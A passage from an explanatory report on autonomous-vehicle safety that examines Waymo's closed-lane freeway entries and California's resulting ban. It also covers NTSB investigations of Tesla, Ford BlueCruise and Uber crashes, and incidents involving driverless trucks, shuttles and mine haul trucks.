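Three of the cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), dated these entries to 5 November, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. That would put them among the eight and make them separate from the three cars that entered closed lanes on 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports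 that the Burlingame cars entered on separate occasions, but these could have been different times on the same day.

The DMV said the Burlingame entries happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", as quoted in ABC Audio's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

It is hard to tell from Waymo's counts whether the June software helped. The number of entries fell only slightly, from 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May to 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But the company restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and by the autumn it had added freeway service in Miami and Austin. If its cars drove several times as many freeway miles in the autumn, the rate of entries per mile would have fallen considerably. The spring count may also be incomplete, because Waymo's report refers to "other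 events" without describing them.

The entries also came in clusters. If the DMV's date for Burlingame is right, at least 18 of the 24 happened on days with three or more: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. One would expect such clusters when every car runs similar software. Human drivers differ in experience and attention, so a closure that confuses one may not confuse the next. But if one Waymo fails to handle an arrangement of cones, others that approach it in the same way are likely to fail too, until the crew moves the cones or the company redirects its cars.

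Because the 24 entries are clustered, they probably represent far fewer than 24 distinct surprises, which makes fixing them one at a time more feasible. But clustering also means that a surprise rare enough to escape testing can put several cars in front of a construction crew in one night. The company can warn the rest of the fleet as soon as it learns about the first mistake, a remedy that individual drivers lack. On 18 May, it either warned the other six cars too late or did not warn them at all.

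### The police traffic break on I-280

On 6 November, the day after the Burlingame entries, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while a crew cleared debris from the road. Officers do this with a traffic break, which Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. One or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass and a gap opens in the traffic ahead of them.

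According to Freedom Bunker, video shows a driverless Waymo overtaking stopped vehicles and trying to get past the patrol cars, with its indicator flashing at one point. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter (2026) describes how an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, and it took several patrol cars to keep it behind the line.

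The debris that prompted the police response may have been an unfamiliar object, but the Waymo never had to identify it. The car instead encountered the response itself, in which familiar objects behaved in an unusual way. A detector could have labelled every patrol car correctly and measured its speed and position without determining why it was weaving. In normal traffic, it is sensible to overtake a slow vehicle, and it is often right to change lanes to stay clear of a patrol car with its lights on. Software that applied either habit to a traffic break would try to go around. It is not known whether the Waymo's software did so.

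Hogan had not heard of traffic breaks before moving to California and was confused by the first one, but slowed down and stayed behind, reasoning that an officer swerving with the lights on probably did not want to be passed. The road worker with the stop sign poses a similar problem. People can often respond well to a situation they have never seen by guessing what the other person wants. Hogan takes this as evidence that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules, and expects developers to address such situations one recall at a time. That may well work for traffic breaks, which are standard practice in California and easy to add to a training set, but it is less promising for whatever an officer improvises at a crash scene.

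The June software shows the limits of such piecemeal repairs. It improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The traffic break involved emergency vehicles, but the reports mention no cones or construction signs near the car. If there were none, the improvement may not have taken effect, even though the car needed to respond in much the same way.

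Better communication might have helped. The Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes April 2026 rules that already provide for temporary exclusion zones, which driverless vehicles must leave or stay out of during a public safety incident. Such a zone works better for a large fire than for a traffic break, which moves along the road and may end before anyone has set the zone's boundary.

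Waymo had a related problem away from freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there and that the last instruction still applied. Waymo finished updating its software to address this problem on 6 November, the day of the traffic break, and later issued a separate recall.

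### California's order and the nationwide pause

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing cars without a human driver on any California freeway. It called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The order has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Rules the DMV adopted in April allowed it to restrict only part of the service, and it left Waymo's permission to drive on city streets unchanged.

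Waymo went further than the order required and stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued freeway tests only with trained staff behind the wheel. A company spokesperson told Kelety that this pause also began on 11 November, although neither the order nor the pause became widely known until 17 November. Two days later the company filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. According to Rivers, Waymo was still working on a remedy as of 30 November, and its freeway trips remained suspended.

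Waymo pointed out that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. It called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents" and described the new recalls as standard steps in validating its technology. It also restricted freeway driving in both April and May before any regulator ordered it to. Hogan, who is critical of the company, thinks the traffic break would probably not have ended very badly because Waymos are good at avoiding collisions.

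The lack of collisions suggests that the cars still detected people and machines after entering a lane by mistake, but 11 events are too few to show that such entries are safe. Even if one entry in five ended in a collision on average, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing none in 11 entries (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09). Workers behind cones may also step off a truck without checking for traffic, because the closure is supposed to keep traffic out. It is also hard to describe 24 entries in seven months as "isolated", especially when 11 of them came after a recall meant to prevent them.

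Waymo stopped using freeways but kept operating on city streets, where it was still providing more than half a million trips a week, even though freeways are usually considered the simple part of the road network. City streets have produced surprises too, and Geo News mentions earlier recalls over how the cars predicted the movement of a towed vehicle and responded to poles. Mistakes on freeways may have worse consequences, because a car that misreads a lane closure on a slow street has far more time to stop. Waymo had also spent much longer on city streets than on freeways. A company that had put the same effort into freeways alone might have had fewer failures there, so the case is weaker evidence against vehicles designed only for highways.

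### What Waymo has not disclosed

NHTSA's form has separate fields for a defect's description and its cause. Waymo left the cause blank in the flood report and in both versions of the June report on construction zones. The descriptions partly explain the causes but leave out details an engineer would want. For the seven Bay Area cars, Waymo did not state how many failed to recognise the construction zone and how many gave priority to another hazard, or what those hazards were. If most of the cars had recognised the zone, better perception would have prevented few of the entries.

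The June report also omits the cars' speeds, how far they travelled inside the closures, how close they came to workers and whether any requested remote assistance. A car that stopped after 20 metres and requested help would count as one entry, as would a car that continued for a kilometre at 60 mph, although the first failure would be fairly harmless and the second serious.

Recalls are also poor evidence of how often unfamiliar objects cause problems. A company issues a recall when it finds a defect that could affect its whole fleet, and it is most likely to notice a defect when the same kind of mistake keeps happening. Cones and closure signs are common enough to produce such a pattern. A single collision with a cattle trough might appear in a crash report but would not necessarily lead to a recall. Familiar objects were enough to shut down Waymo's freeway service, but its recalls cannot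 establish that strange objects are a minor problem on freeways.

Human drivers also enter closed lanes, sometimes drunk or distracted, and occasionally kill workers there. Nobody outside the company can tell from the 24 entries alone whether its cars entered closed lanes more often than people do. The most useful missing figure is the number of freeway miles the cars drove, preferably with the number of work zones they passed correctly.

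## What do investigated crashes of human-supervised systems show?

Crash investigators usually learn more about causes than Waymo discloses in its recall notices. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents but does not regulate vehicles, recovers the recording modules from wrecked cars and works out what the sensors detected in the last few seconds before the crash. Most of its automated-driving cases involve cars that needed a human supervisor. In every crash described below, the software failed to deal with something in the car's path and the supervisor did not react in time.

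### Trailers across the road

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The car hit the truck's refrigerated semitrailer and passed underneath, and its driver died, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems and a Tractor-Semitrailer Truck* (2017). On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a semitrailer that was crossing a highway at about 11 mph in Delray Beach, Florida. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint and lost its roof as it went under, and its driver also died.

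Tesla said after the Williston crash that Autopilot had failed to perceive the white trailer against a brightly lit sky. The regulator's investigation, NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), covered 43,781 Teslas and closed in January 2017 without finding a defect. NHTSA noted that manufacturers had not designed the automatic braking of the time to work reliably when another vehicle crossed the car's path. It also found that the driver should have been able to see the trailer for at least seven seconds.

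Both roads allowed traffic to cross, so neither was a freeway. Tesla told owners that Autopilot's steering function was for highways with a centre divider and no cross-traffic, but drivers could turn it on wherever the car detected lane markings. If the software had allowed it only on such highways, neither car would have been on Autopilot. The two crashes are therefore good evidence for restricting a system to freeways, as long as the software enforces the restriction. The NTSB asked Tesla in 2017 to enforce a limit, and in 2020 it rated the company's response unacceptable.

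### A barrier and a fire truck

Autopilot also failed on freeways. On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X was following another car at about 65 mph on US 101 in Mountain View, California. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation and a Crash Attenuator* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds. At 5.9 seconds before impact, Autopilot steered left into the paved triangle between the through lanes and an exit lane. The markings there were worn, and Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost the lane line for a moment or picked up a stronger one on the left. Two seconds later, the car no longer detected the vehicle it had been following, so it accelerated from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set.

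The triangle ended at a crash cushion, a device that crumples to protect drivers from the end of a concrete barrier. An earlier crash had crushed it. The Tesla hit it at 71 mph without warning the driver or braking. The driver, who had a game open on his phone, died.

Tesla had not designed the car's collision avoidance to detect crash cushions, and NHTSA did not require this. The cushion was an unmodelled object, like a fallen ladder. But the car reached it only because it had first misidentified the lane, one of the most familiar features of a road.

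Human drivers had also hit the cushion at least five times in the previous three years, and the state repaired it more than twice as often as any other left-exit cushion in the district. The Tesla's data show that Autopilot had also steered left at what appears to be the same place on 27 February and 19 March, and that the driver corrected it within two seconds both times.

Two months before the Mountain View crash, a Tesla Model S was following another vehicle on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire crew attending a collision had parked its truck diagonally across the lane, with the emergency lights on. The vehicle in front changed lanes to avoid it, and the Tesla accelerated and hit the truck at 31 mph. According to the NTSB, the car sounded a collision warning about half a second before impact, but its automatic emergency brakes did not engage. The driver reported no injuries.

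The NTSB concluded in 2020 that NHTSA had failed to investigate Autopilot thoroughly. Crashes into stopped emergency vehicles prompted NHTSA to open a wider investigation in 2021.

### Why a stationary object is hard to deal with at speed

A stopped vehicle reflects radar perfectly well. The difficulty lies in deciding whether the reflection matters. Radar measures how quickly the distance to an object is shrinking, and the software then takes out the car's own motion:

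u = v cos θ − c

Here v is the car's speed, θ is the angle between its direction of travel and the object, c is the measured closing speed, and u is the object's own speed away from the car. If a car travelling at 65 mph closes at 10 mph on an object straight ahead, the object must be moving away at 55 mph, so it is almost certainly a vehicle. If the closing speed is 65 mph, u is zero, and the object could be a stopped car, an overhead sign, a bridge or a drain cover. A trailer crossing at right angles also gives a u near zero, because almost none of its motion is towards or away from the car. This may have contributed to the Florida crashes.

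Radar can fail to show whether an object is in the lane because it measures direction less precisely than distance. At 150 metres, an error of one degree shifts an object's measured position 2.6 metres sideways, enough to make a roadside sign appear to be in the lane. Many car radars measure height even less precisely, which makes it hard to distinguish a bridge from a car stopped underneath it.

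False alarms then become a problem because real obstacles are rare. In a hypothetical example, a car passes 500 signs, bridges and barriers an hour, and its radar software wrongly places one in 10,000 of them in the lane, producing a false alarm every 20 hours. If the car comes up behind a stopped vehicle once every 2,000 hours, there are 100 false alarms for every real one. Braking hard for every alarm on a freeway would itself cause crashes, so developers often discount radar returns from stationary objects unless another sensor confirms them.

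The other sensor is usually a camera, whose software has to recognise the object from the examples it learned. Pictures collected by a car in traffic will mostly show other vehicles squarely from behind. A trailer seen from the side, or a fire truck parked diagonally, looks quite different, and a crash cushion may have no category at all. The NTSB found that Tesla's collision avoidance, like most manufacturers', was built and tested mainly for certain vehicle profiles. Requiring both sensors to agree removes many false alarms, but it also lowers the chance of responding to a real obstacle:

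P(response) = P(radar) × P(camera | radar)

If the radar flags 95% of stopped vehicles and the camera confirms 60% of those, the car responds to 57% of all stopped vehicles. For an object the camera software was never trained to recognize, the camera's confirmation rate may be close to zero, however good the radar is.

A vehicle in front makes this harder by hiding the obstacle. When that vehicle moves aside, the cruise control may also treat the lane as open and speed up, as the Tesla did in Culver City.

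### Ford's hands-free system

Ford's BlueCruise is a better test of restricting a system to freeways than Autopilot, because its software enforces the restriction. This Level 2 system allows hands-free driving only on mapped roads that vehicles enter and leave by ramps. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise at 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, and the Honda's driver died. Eight days later, another Mach-E travelling at 72 mph hit two cars stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. Both crashes happened at night, and neither Ford braked.

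The cars had two functions that might have stopped them, and NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) explains why neither did. One was adaptive cruise control, which normally slows the car for traffic ahead. Ford had designed it to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, with "stationary" meaning any vehicle the sensors had never registered as moving. It could still slow for a queue it had tracked coming to a halt, but not for a car that had stopped before coming into range. Ford said it worried that the sensors would mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and that sudden needless braking would endanger surrounding traffic. The owner's manual warned in general terms about the limits of cruise control but did not mention this one.

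The other function, automatic emergency braking, worked at any speed for vehicles, but it engaged only if the combined radar and camera data reached 5 on a confidence scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, two seconds before impact, the car was tracking a moving vehicle, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped cars. It then registered no vehicle ahead for about a second. It detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, from 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0. The camera never registered a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection came from radar alone. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

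The freeway restriction kept BlueCruise's hands-free mode away from crossing trucks like the ones in Florida. But it also confined that mode to roads where people drive faster than 65 mph, and above that speed the cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles.

Ford's engineers knew that stopped cars were a hazard and relied on the driver to avoid them. But the drivers were poorly prepared to respond. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second in the five seconds before the crash, in glances of 0.4 seconds or less, and each glance reset the timer for the distraction alert. The driver in Philadelphia was drunk and probably using a phone. When investigators had someone hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel and look at it, Ford's monitoring camera recorded that person as watching the road.

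The Philadelphia crash also happened in a work zone. The speed limit there was 45 mph, but Ford's detailed map still listed 55, and entering a work zone did not by itself switch off hands-free driving. As when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes, the car's map did not reflect a temporary change to the road.

Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of radar-and-camera braking to respond to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. The weakness seen in Culver City was therefore still present six years later in another company's cars. NHTSA's defects office has also opened an investigation, according to WardsAuto.

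Safety ratings gave buyers little warning. The Mach-E did well in tests of automatic braking for a stopped vehicle, but the two American programmes tested at no more than 25 mph and the European one at no more than 50 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which runs one of the American programmes, raised its maximum test speed to 43 mph in April 2025.

A new federal standard goes further, requiring automatic braking on most new cars from September 2029 to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph, in daylight and darkness. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must engage, but the standard does not specify how much they must slow the car. Even late braking could save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car doing 74 mph that began braking 45 metres from a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the risk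 of serious or fatal injury is about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

The new standard covers vehicles and pedestrians, so a car could meet it and still drive into a crash cushion or a ladder. The NTSB had asked NHTSA in 2020 to add roadside hardware and other common obstacles to its safety-rating tests.

### The changing labels in Tempe

The best documented classification failure happened on a city street, not a freeway. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street with a 45 mph speed limit in Tempe, Arizona. Uber did not allow the automated driving system it was developing to operate on highways. The operator behind the wheel, who was there to supervise the system, was streaming a television show on her phone.

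The vehicle had lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, many more sensors than the Fords. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. The NTSB obtained the labels the software then gave her and the path it predicted with each one.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
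| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and continuing along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moves into the car's lane |

The software predicted paths from two things: where an object had recently been, and a typical goal for objects with that label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along it. Working out a velocity takes at least two positions:

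velocity = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object. With only one position it could not calculate a velocity, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted long enough for a second position, the software used the goal it assigned to objects with that label and predicted that she would travel along the lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, neither prediction put her in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds the software placed her partly in the car's lane, but it still predicted that she would not move and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and the car could no longer steer around her. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it would by then have had a record of more than four seconds of steady movement across the road.

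Even with the right label, Uber's software might not have predicted the crossing. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 116 metres away. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed movement, which required the label "pedestrian" to stay the same from one moment to the next. Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks.

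Uber had also programmed the car to delay emergency braking. When the software detected the hazard 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator during that second. Uber said it had added the delay because of concerns about false alarms, the same concern that led Ford to ignore stationary vehicles when its system was operating above 65 mph. The software also limited braking to 7 m/s². At that rate the car needed about 27 metres to stop, and it had about 22. Because the software could not avoid the collision within that limit, it did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

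Uber had disabled the factory emergency braking on its modified Volvo to avoid possible radar interference. When Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, recreated the crash with a standard Volvo of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The much simpler factory system might therefore have done better than the one Uber was developing.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also reported that hard braking for false emergencies did not increase after it removed the delay. If so, the delay had prevented few false alarms, if any.

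IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* reports that Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. Most were minor, and any in which another driver rear-ended a slow or cautious test car would tell us little about perception. In one, however, the vehicle drove into a bollard beside a bicycle lane.

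### What carries over to driverless vehicles

These crashes can't show how often a current driverless vehicle would miss a stopped car. The Fords relied on radar and cameras to detect obstacles. Driverless taxis such as Waymo's also have lidar, which measures an object's position and shape directly, so their software has less need to discount stationary objects. The Uber software dates from 2018, and the company changed it within months.

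Ford could also let its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at high speed because a driver was supposed to be watching. That rule would be hard to defend in a vehicle with no driver, so developers of driverless vehicles would probably spend more on sensors and accept more false alarms.

Crash investigations are a poor basis for estimating failure rates, even for the systems they cover. The NTSB investigates a small number of crashes, usually severe ones, and nobody counts the stopped vehicles for which a Ford or Tesla braked correctly. Attentive drivers also correct some failures before they cause a crash. The driver in Mountain View had corrected Autopilot twice before his crash, and neither correction would have appeared in a crash database. The NTSB also considers NHTSA's data on driver-assistance crashes probably incomplete, partly because manufacturers often do not learn of crashes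 promptly.

Some of these failures could also occur in other systems. Lidar would have helped the Fords, but the Uber vehicle had lidar and detected the woman in plenty of time. It failed later, when its software used the detections to assign a label and the label to predict her path. Any system that predicts movement partly from labels could make a similar mistake, including on a freeway, where it might give a person pushing a broken-down motorcycle along the shoulder several labels in a few seconds.

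Developers of driverless vehicles also still have to weigh missed obstacles against needless braking. Better sensors make both errors less common, but developers must decide how much evidence is enough to brake hard at 65 mph. In the Ford and Uber cases, investigators found that decision in specific design rules: a speed above which the car ignored stationary vehicles, a required level of confidence, and a one-second delay. Before a crash happens, a regulator could ask developers whether their vehicles have rules like these and whether their software keeps an object's history when its label changes.

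## Do trucks on fixed routes, shuttles and closed sites meet fewer surprises?

Controlling who can enter a site prevents many surprises. A mine or rail yard has no drunk drivers coming the wrong way and no mattresses falling off vans. Accidents there more often begin with miscommunication between the control system and site staff, and the vehicle hits something ordinary, such as a water cart. The harm depends heavily on speed and on whether the vehicle can safely stop where it is. A rule that only lists the permitted roads does not control who enters them, limit speed or ensure that vehicles can stop safely.

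### Freight on fixed highway routes

A freight company can choose a few routes and learn them thoroughly, whereas the Teslas and Fords in the crashes above went wherever their owners took them. Aurora Innovation began driverless deliveries in Texas in spring 2025, at first only by day between Dallas and Houston. Jacobs reports in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that the company later added night driving and longer routes, including a 1,000-mile run from Fort Worth to Phoenix.

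On a fixed route, a company can supervise its trucks over every mile before it runs them without a supervisor. Aurora did this between Dallas and Laredo in six weeks, according to its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). It then had 12 routes, though humans still supervised the trucks between Dallas and Oklahoma City. But Aurora can't control who else uses Interstate 45, so its trucks can meet the same debris and wrong-way drivers as any other vehicle there. They also use some city streets, including seven miles to and from the highway in Houston.

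Aurora reported over 370,000 driverless miles by April 2026, with "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions". *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) puts the total at nearly 440,000 by the end of June, and Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* reports that it passed 500,000 by 8 October. That is a good start, but far too little driving to establish a rate of serious crashes. At the Interstate average of 0.57 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, the expected number of deaths in 500,000 miles is about 0.003.

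The word "attributed" also leaves out any collision that Aurora blames on someone else. If a truck brakes needlessly for a shadow and gets hit from behind, the collision might not count. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, within five days if the crash meets certain criteria and monthly otherwise. Those reports are better for counting collisions than a shareholder letter, though they too would miss a surprise that ended without a crash.

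Many of the driverless trucks also had a person aboard. After the 2025 launch, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put an observer in the driver's seat. Aurora told Lockridge that no safety or technical problem had prompted this and that the observers did not interact with the truck while it drove itself. In July 2026 Aurora introduced International trucks with new hardware and nobody behind the wheel, although a roadside assistant sometimes rides in the back. Most of the 500,000 miles therefore come from the older trucks.

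US regulatory data gives some indication of how often Aurora's trucks stop unexpectedly. A driver who stops a truck on a highway normally has to set out warning triangles. A driverless truck cannot do this, so the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) allowed Aurora to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. From 10 October 2025 to 9 January 2026, 34 Aurora trucks travelled over 500,000 miles and had their beacons on for nearly 10 hours in total, or about one hour for every 50,000 miles, according to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026).

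Most of that driving must have been supervised. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) puts its driverless total at just over 100,000 miles in early October, and its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) puts it at just over 250,000 in January. FMCSA gave neither the number of stops nor their causes, so flat tyres could account for most of the ten hours. Aurora also said that none of its trucks was in a collision while stopped with the beacons on, but ten hours is a short test of whether other drivers notice a stationary truck in time.

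FMCSA refused Aurora's first request to use beacons in December 2024 because it lacked "necessary monitoring controls", but granted a five-year exemption in October 2026. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light*, the agency accepted that a beacon might not work properly on a truck lying on its side, but had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often than triangles. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that the Truck Safety Coalition, which opposed the exemption, complained of a "scarcity of information" about driverless trucks. By July 2026, outside engineers at a firm called Edge Case had reviewed a sample of the evidence in Aurora's safety case and approved of what they found. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, but the companies said he had no influence on the findings, according to Truck News'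 *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*.

Aurora's record is hardest to compare with Waymo's on construction. In May 2026 Aurora was still validating driverless operation in more severe rain and in what it called "the full spectrum of complex construction scenarios" on its routes. So its trucks built up their record before the company considered them ready for all the roadworks they might meet. With only ten routes, Aurora can check each one for planned closures, but this will get harder as it carries out its plans to add routes and let trucks change course mid-trip.

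Better sensors may help trucks detect obstacles in time to stop. Aurora says its newest lidar has a range of one kilometre, which gives 34 seconds of warning at highway speed. A loaded truck needs roughly 155 metres to stop from 65 mph. But detecting a laser pulse reflected from a large vehicle a kilometre away is much easier than recognising a pallet. At that distance, a pallet 15 cm high spans less than a hundredth of a degree, and a bend or another truck will often hide it.

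A perfect view of the road would not have prevented the best-known crash of a self-driving truck. On 6 April 2022, a TuSimple truck suddenly turned left on Interstate 10 near Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. The safety driver and engineer aboard were not injured. The Wall Street Journal, citing an internal company document, reported that someone in the cab had switched on the automated system without restarting it properly. The software then carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old and should have been deleted.

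At 65 mph a truck travels 2.7 miles in two and a half minutes, so the command was meant for a different stretch of road. TuSimple blamed human error, but software that checked the age of its commands would have rejected this one. The fault was unrelated to the number of objects on the freeway, but freeway speed made it more dangerous because a safety driver has almost no time to correct a sharp turn at 65 mph.

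### Slow shuttles

Low-speed shuttles usually share their routes with other people, but they can stop almost anywhere without creating much danger. On 8 November 2017, a driverless shuttle on its first day of public service in Las Vegas came up behind a delivery truck that was reversing into an alley. According to the NTSB, the shuttle's lidar detected the truck, and the shuttle slowed to stop about three metres away, as its developers intended. The truck kept reversing and hit it. Nobody was hurt.

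The truck driver had expected the shuttle to stop farther back and leave him room. A human driver in the shuttle's place would probably have sounded the horn or backed up. The attendant on board could have driven the shuttle manually, but the hand-held controller was in a storage compartment. The NTSB named the truck driver's expectation as a cause and the attendant's inability to take control as a contributing factor. In this report's terms, the surprise was a known object behaving in a way the developers had not planned for, and better detection would not have helped. Aurora's trucks also cannot sound their horns autonomously, according to Financial Express.

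The athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics was a more controlled setting. Only accredited people could enter, and Toyota's e-Palette shuttles drove slowly along set routes with an operator aboard and guides at the crossings. On 26 August 2021, one of them, moving at about 1 or 2 km/h, hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor, at a pedestrian crossing. The shuttle had stopped at a junction, and the operator had just set it moving again. Toyota said the sensors detected Kitazono and both the automatic brakes and the operator responded, but too late. Kitazono was not seriously injured, but he missed his event.

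Pedestrians who cannot see an approaching vehicle are uncommon on most streets, but the organisers of a Paralympic village know that many will live there. Because they controlled entry, they knew unusually precisely who the shuttle would meet. Someone still had to work out what this implied, for instance that a pedestrian might not step back when a shuttle began to move. At city speeds, the same mistake could have killed the pedestrian involved. Toyota dealt with the problem largely by adding staff, both on board and at the junctions, when it resumed the service a few days later.

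### Mines

Large open-pit mines in Western Australia are much more strictly controlled. They admit trained staff and approved vehicles, and a central system assigns routes to the driverless haul trucks. Manned vehicles transmit their positions by radio, so the system can keep the trucks away from a water cart, for example, without recognising it by its shape. This avoids much of the difficulty that a freeway vehicle has with unfamiliar objects, as long as the system's information is correct.

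During a night shift at a mine, a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop back towards an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not expect the truck to turn. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the truck detected the cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time to avoid a collision. The cart's driver had minor injuries.

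Waymo's cars entered closed ramps because their map did not show that the road had changed. At the mine, staff had changed the map but not the road. The cart had a screen that could show the truck's planned path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. Either mismatch can occur wherever people and software rely on separate descriptions of the same road, even if strangers are kept out.

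In a second case, at another mine, two driverless trucks stopped successfully when a communications trailer failed. They were still connected, but stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact and the control system had placed a protective zone around those vehicles. Staff wrongly assumed that the two trucks had lost their connection and could not move, so they sent two operators to board them and drive them away. Staff then deactivated the disconnected vehicles one by one. When they reached the last one, the zone disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off while the operators were trying to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

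*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the state's mine safety regulator at the time, lists the trucks' failure to detect a person about to board among the contributory causes. The operators did not check the lights that showed whether the trucks were safe to approach, and earlier communication failures may have made them less wary. The incident also shows a weakness in treating a stopped vehicle as safe. A minimal risk condition protects the people who come to help only if they can tell why the vehicle has stopped and what could restart it.

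Other accidents involved no outsider either. A mine can control its traffic much more easily than the grip of its dirt roads. Two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine on 16 March 2019, apparently because of road conditions rather than a fault in the control system, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar*. Fully Loaded quotes the regulator, which stressed the need to verify local conditions after a slow-speed collision between autonomous trucks at a Fortescue mine in February 2019.

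Keeping people out of a closed area sometimes fails as well. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes an accident with a haul truck that was not reported to be driverless. Supervisors in a light vehicle saw an empty truck leave a restricted area and assumed they could go in for a quick inspection. They had every reason to know the rules but skipped the entry procedure, and a loaded truck travelling at about 20 km/h collided with them on their way out. A developer who assumes that nobody will enter a closed area is relying on staff to follow the rules even when they are tired or hurried at night.

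None of these cases involved an object that the software had no category for. But the regulator's reports, like recalls and crash investigations, cover only selected incidents, so they can't show that mines have solved that problem. They also leave out how many hours the trucks worked, so nobody can use them to calculate an incident rate or compare it with a freeway's. Research on the subject started late. A library record describes *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (Pascoe, 2020) as the first such evaluation.

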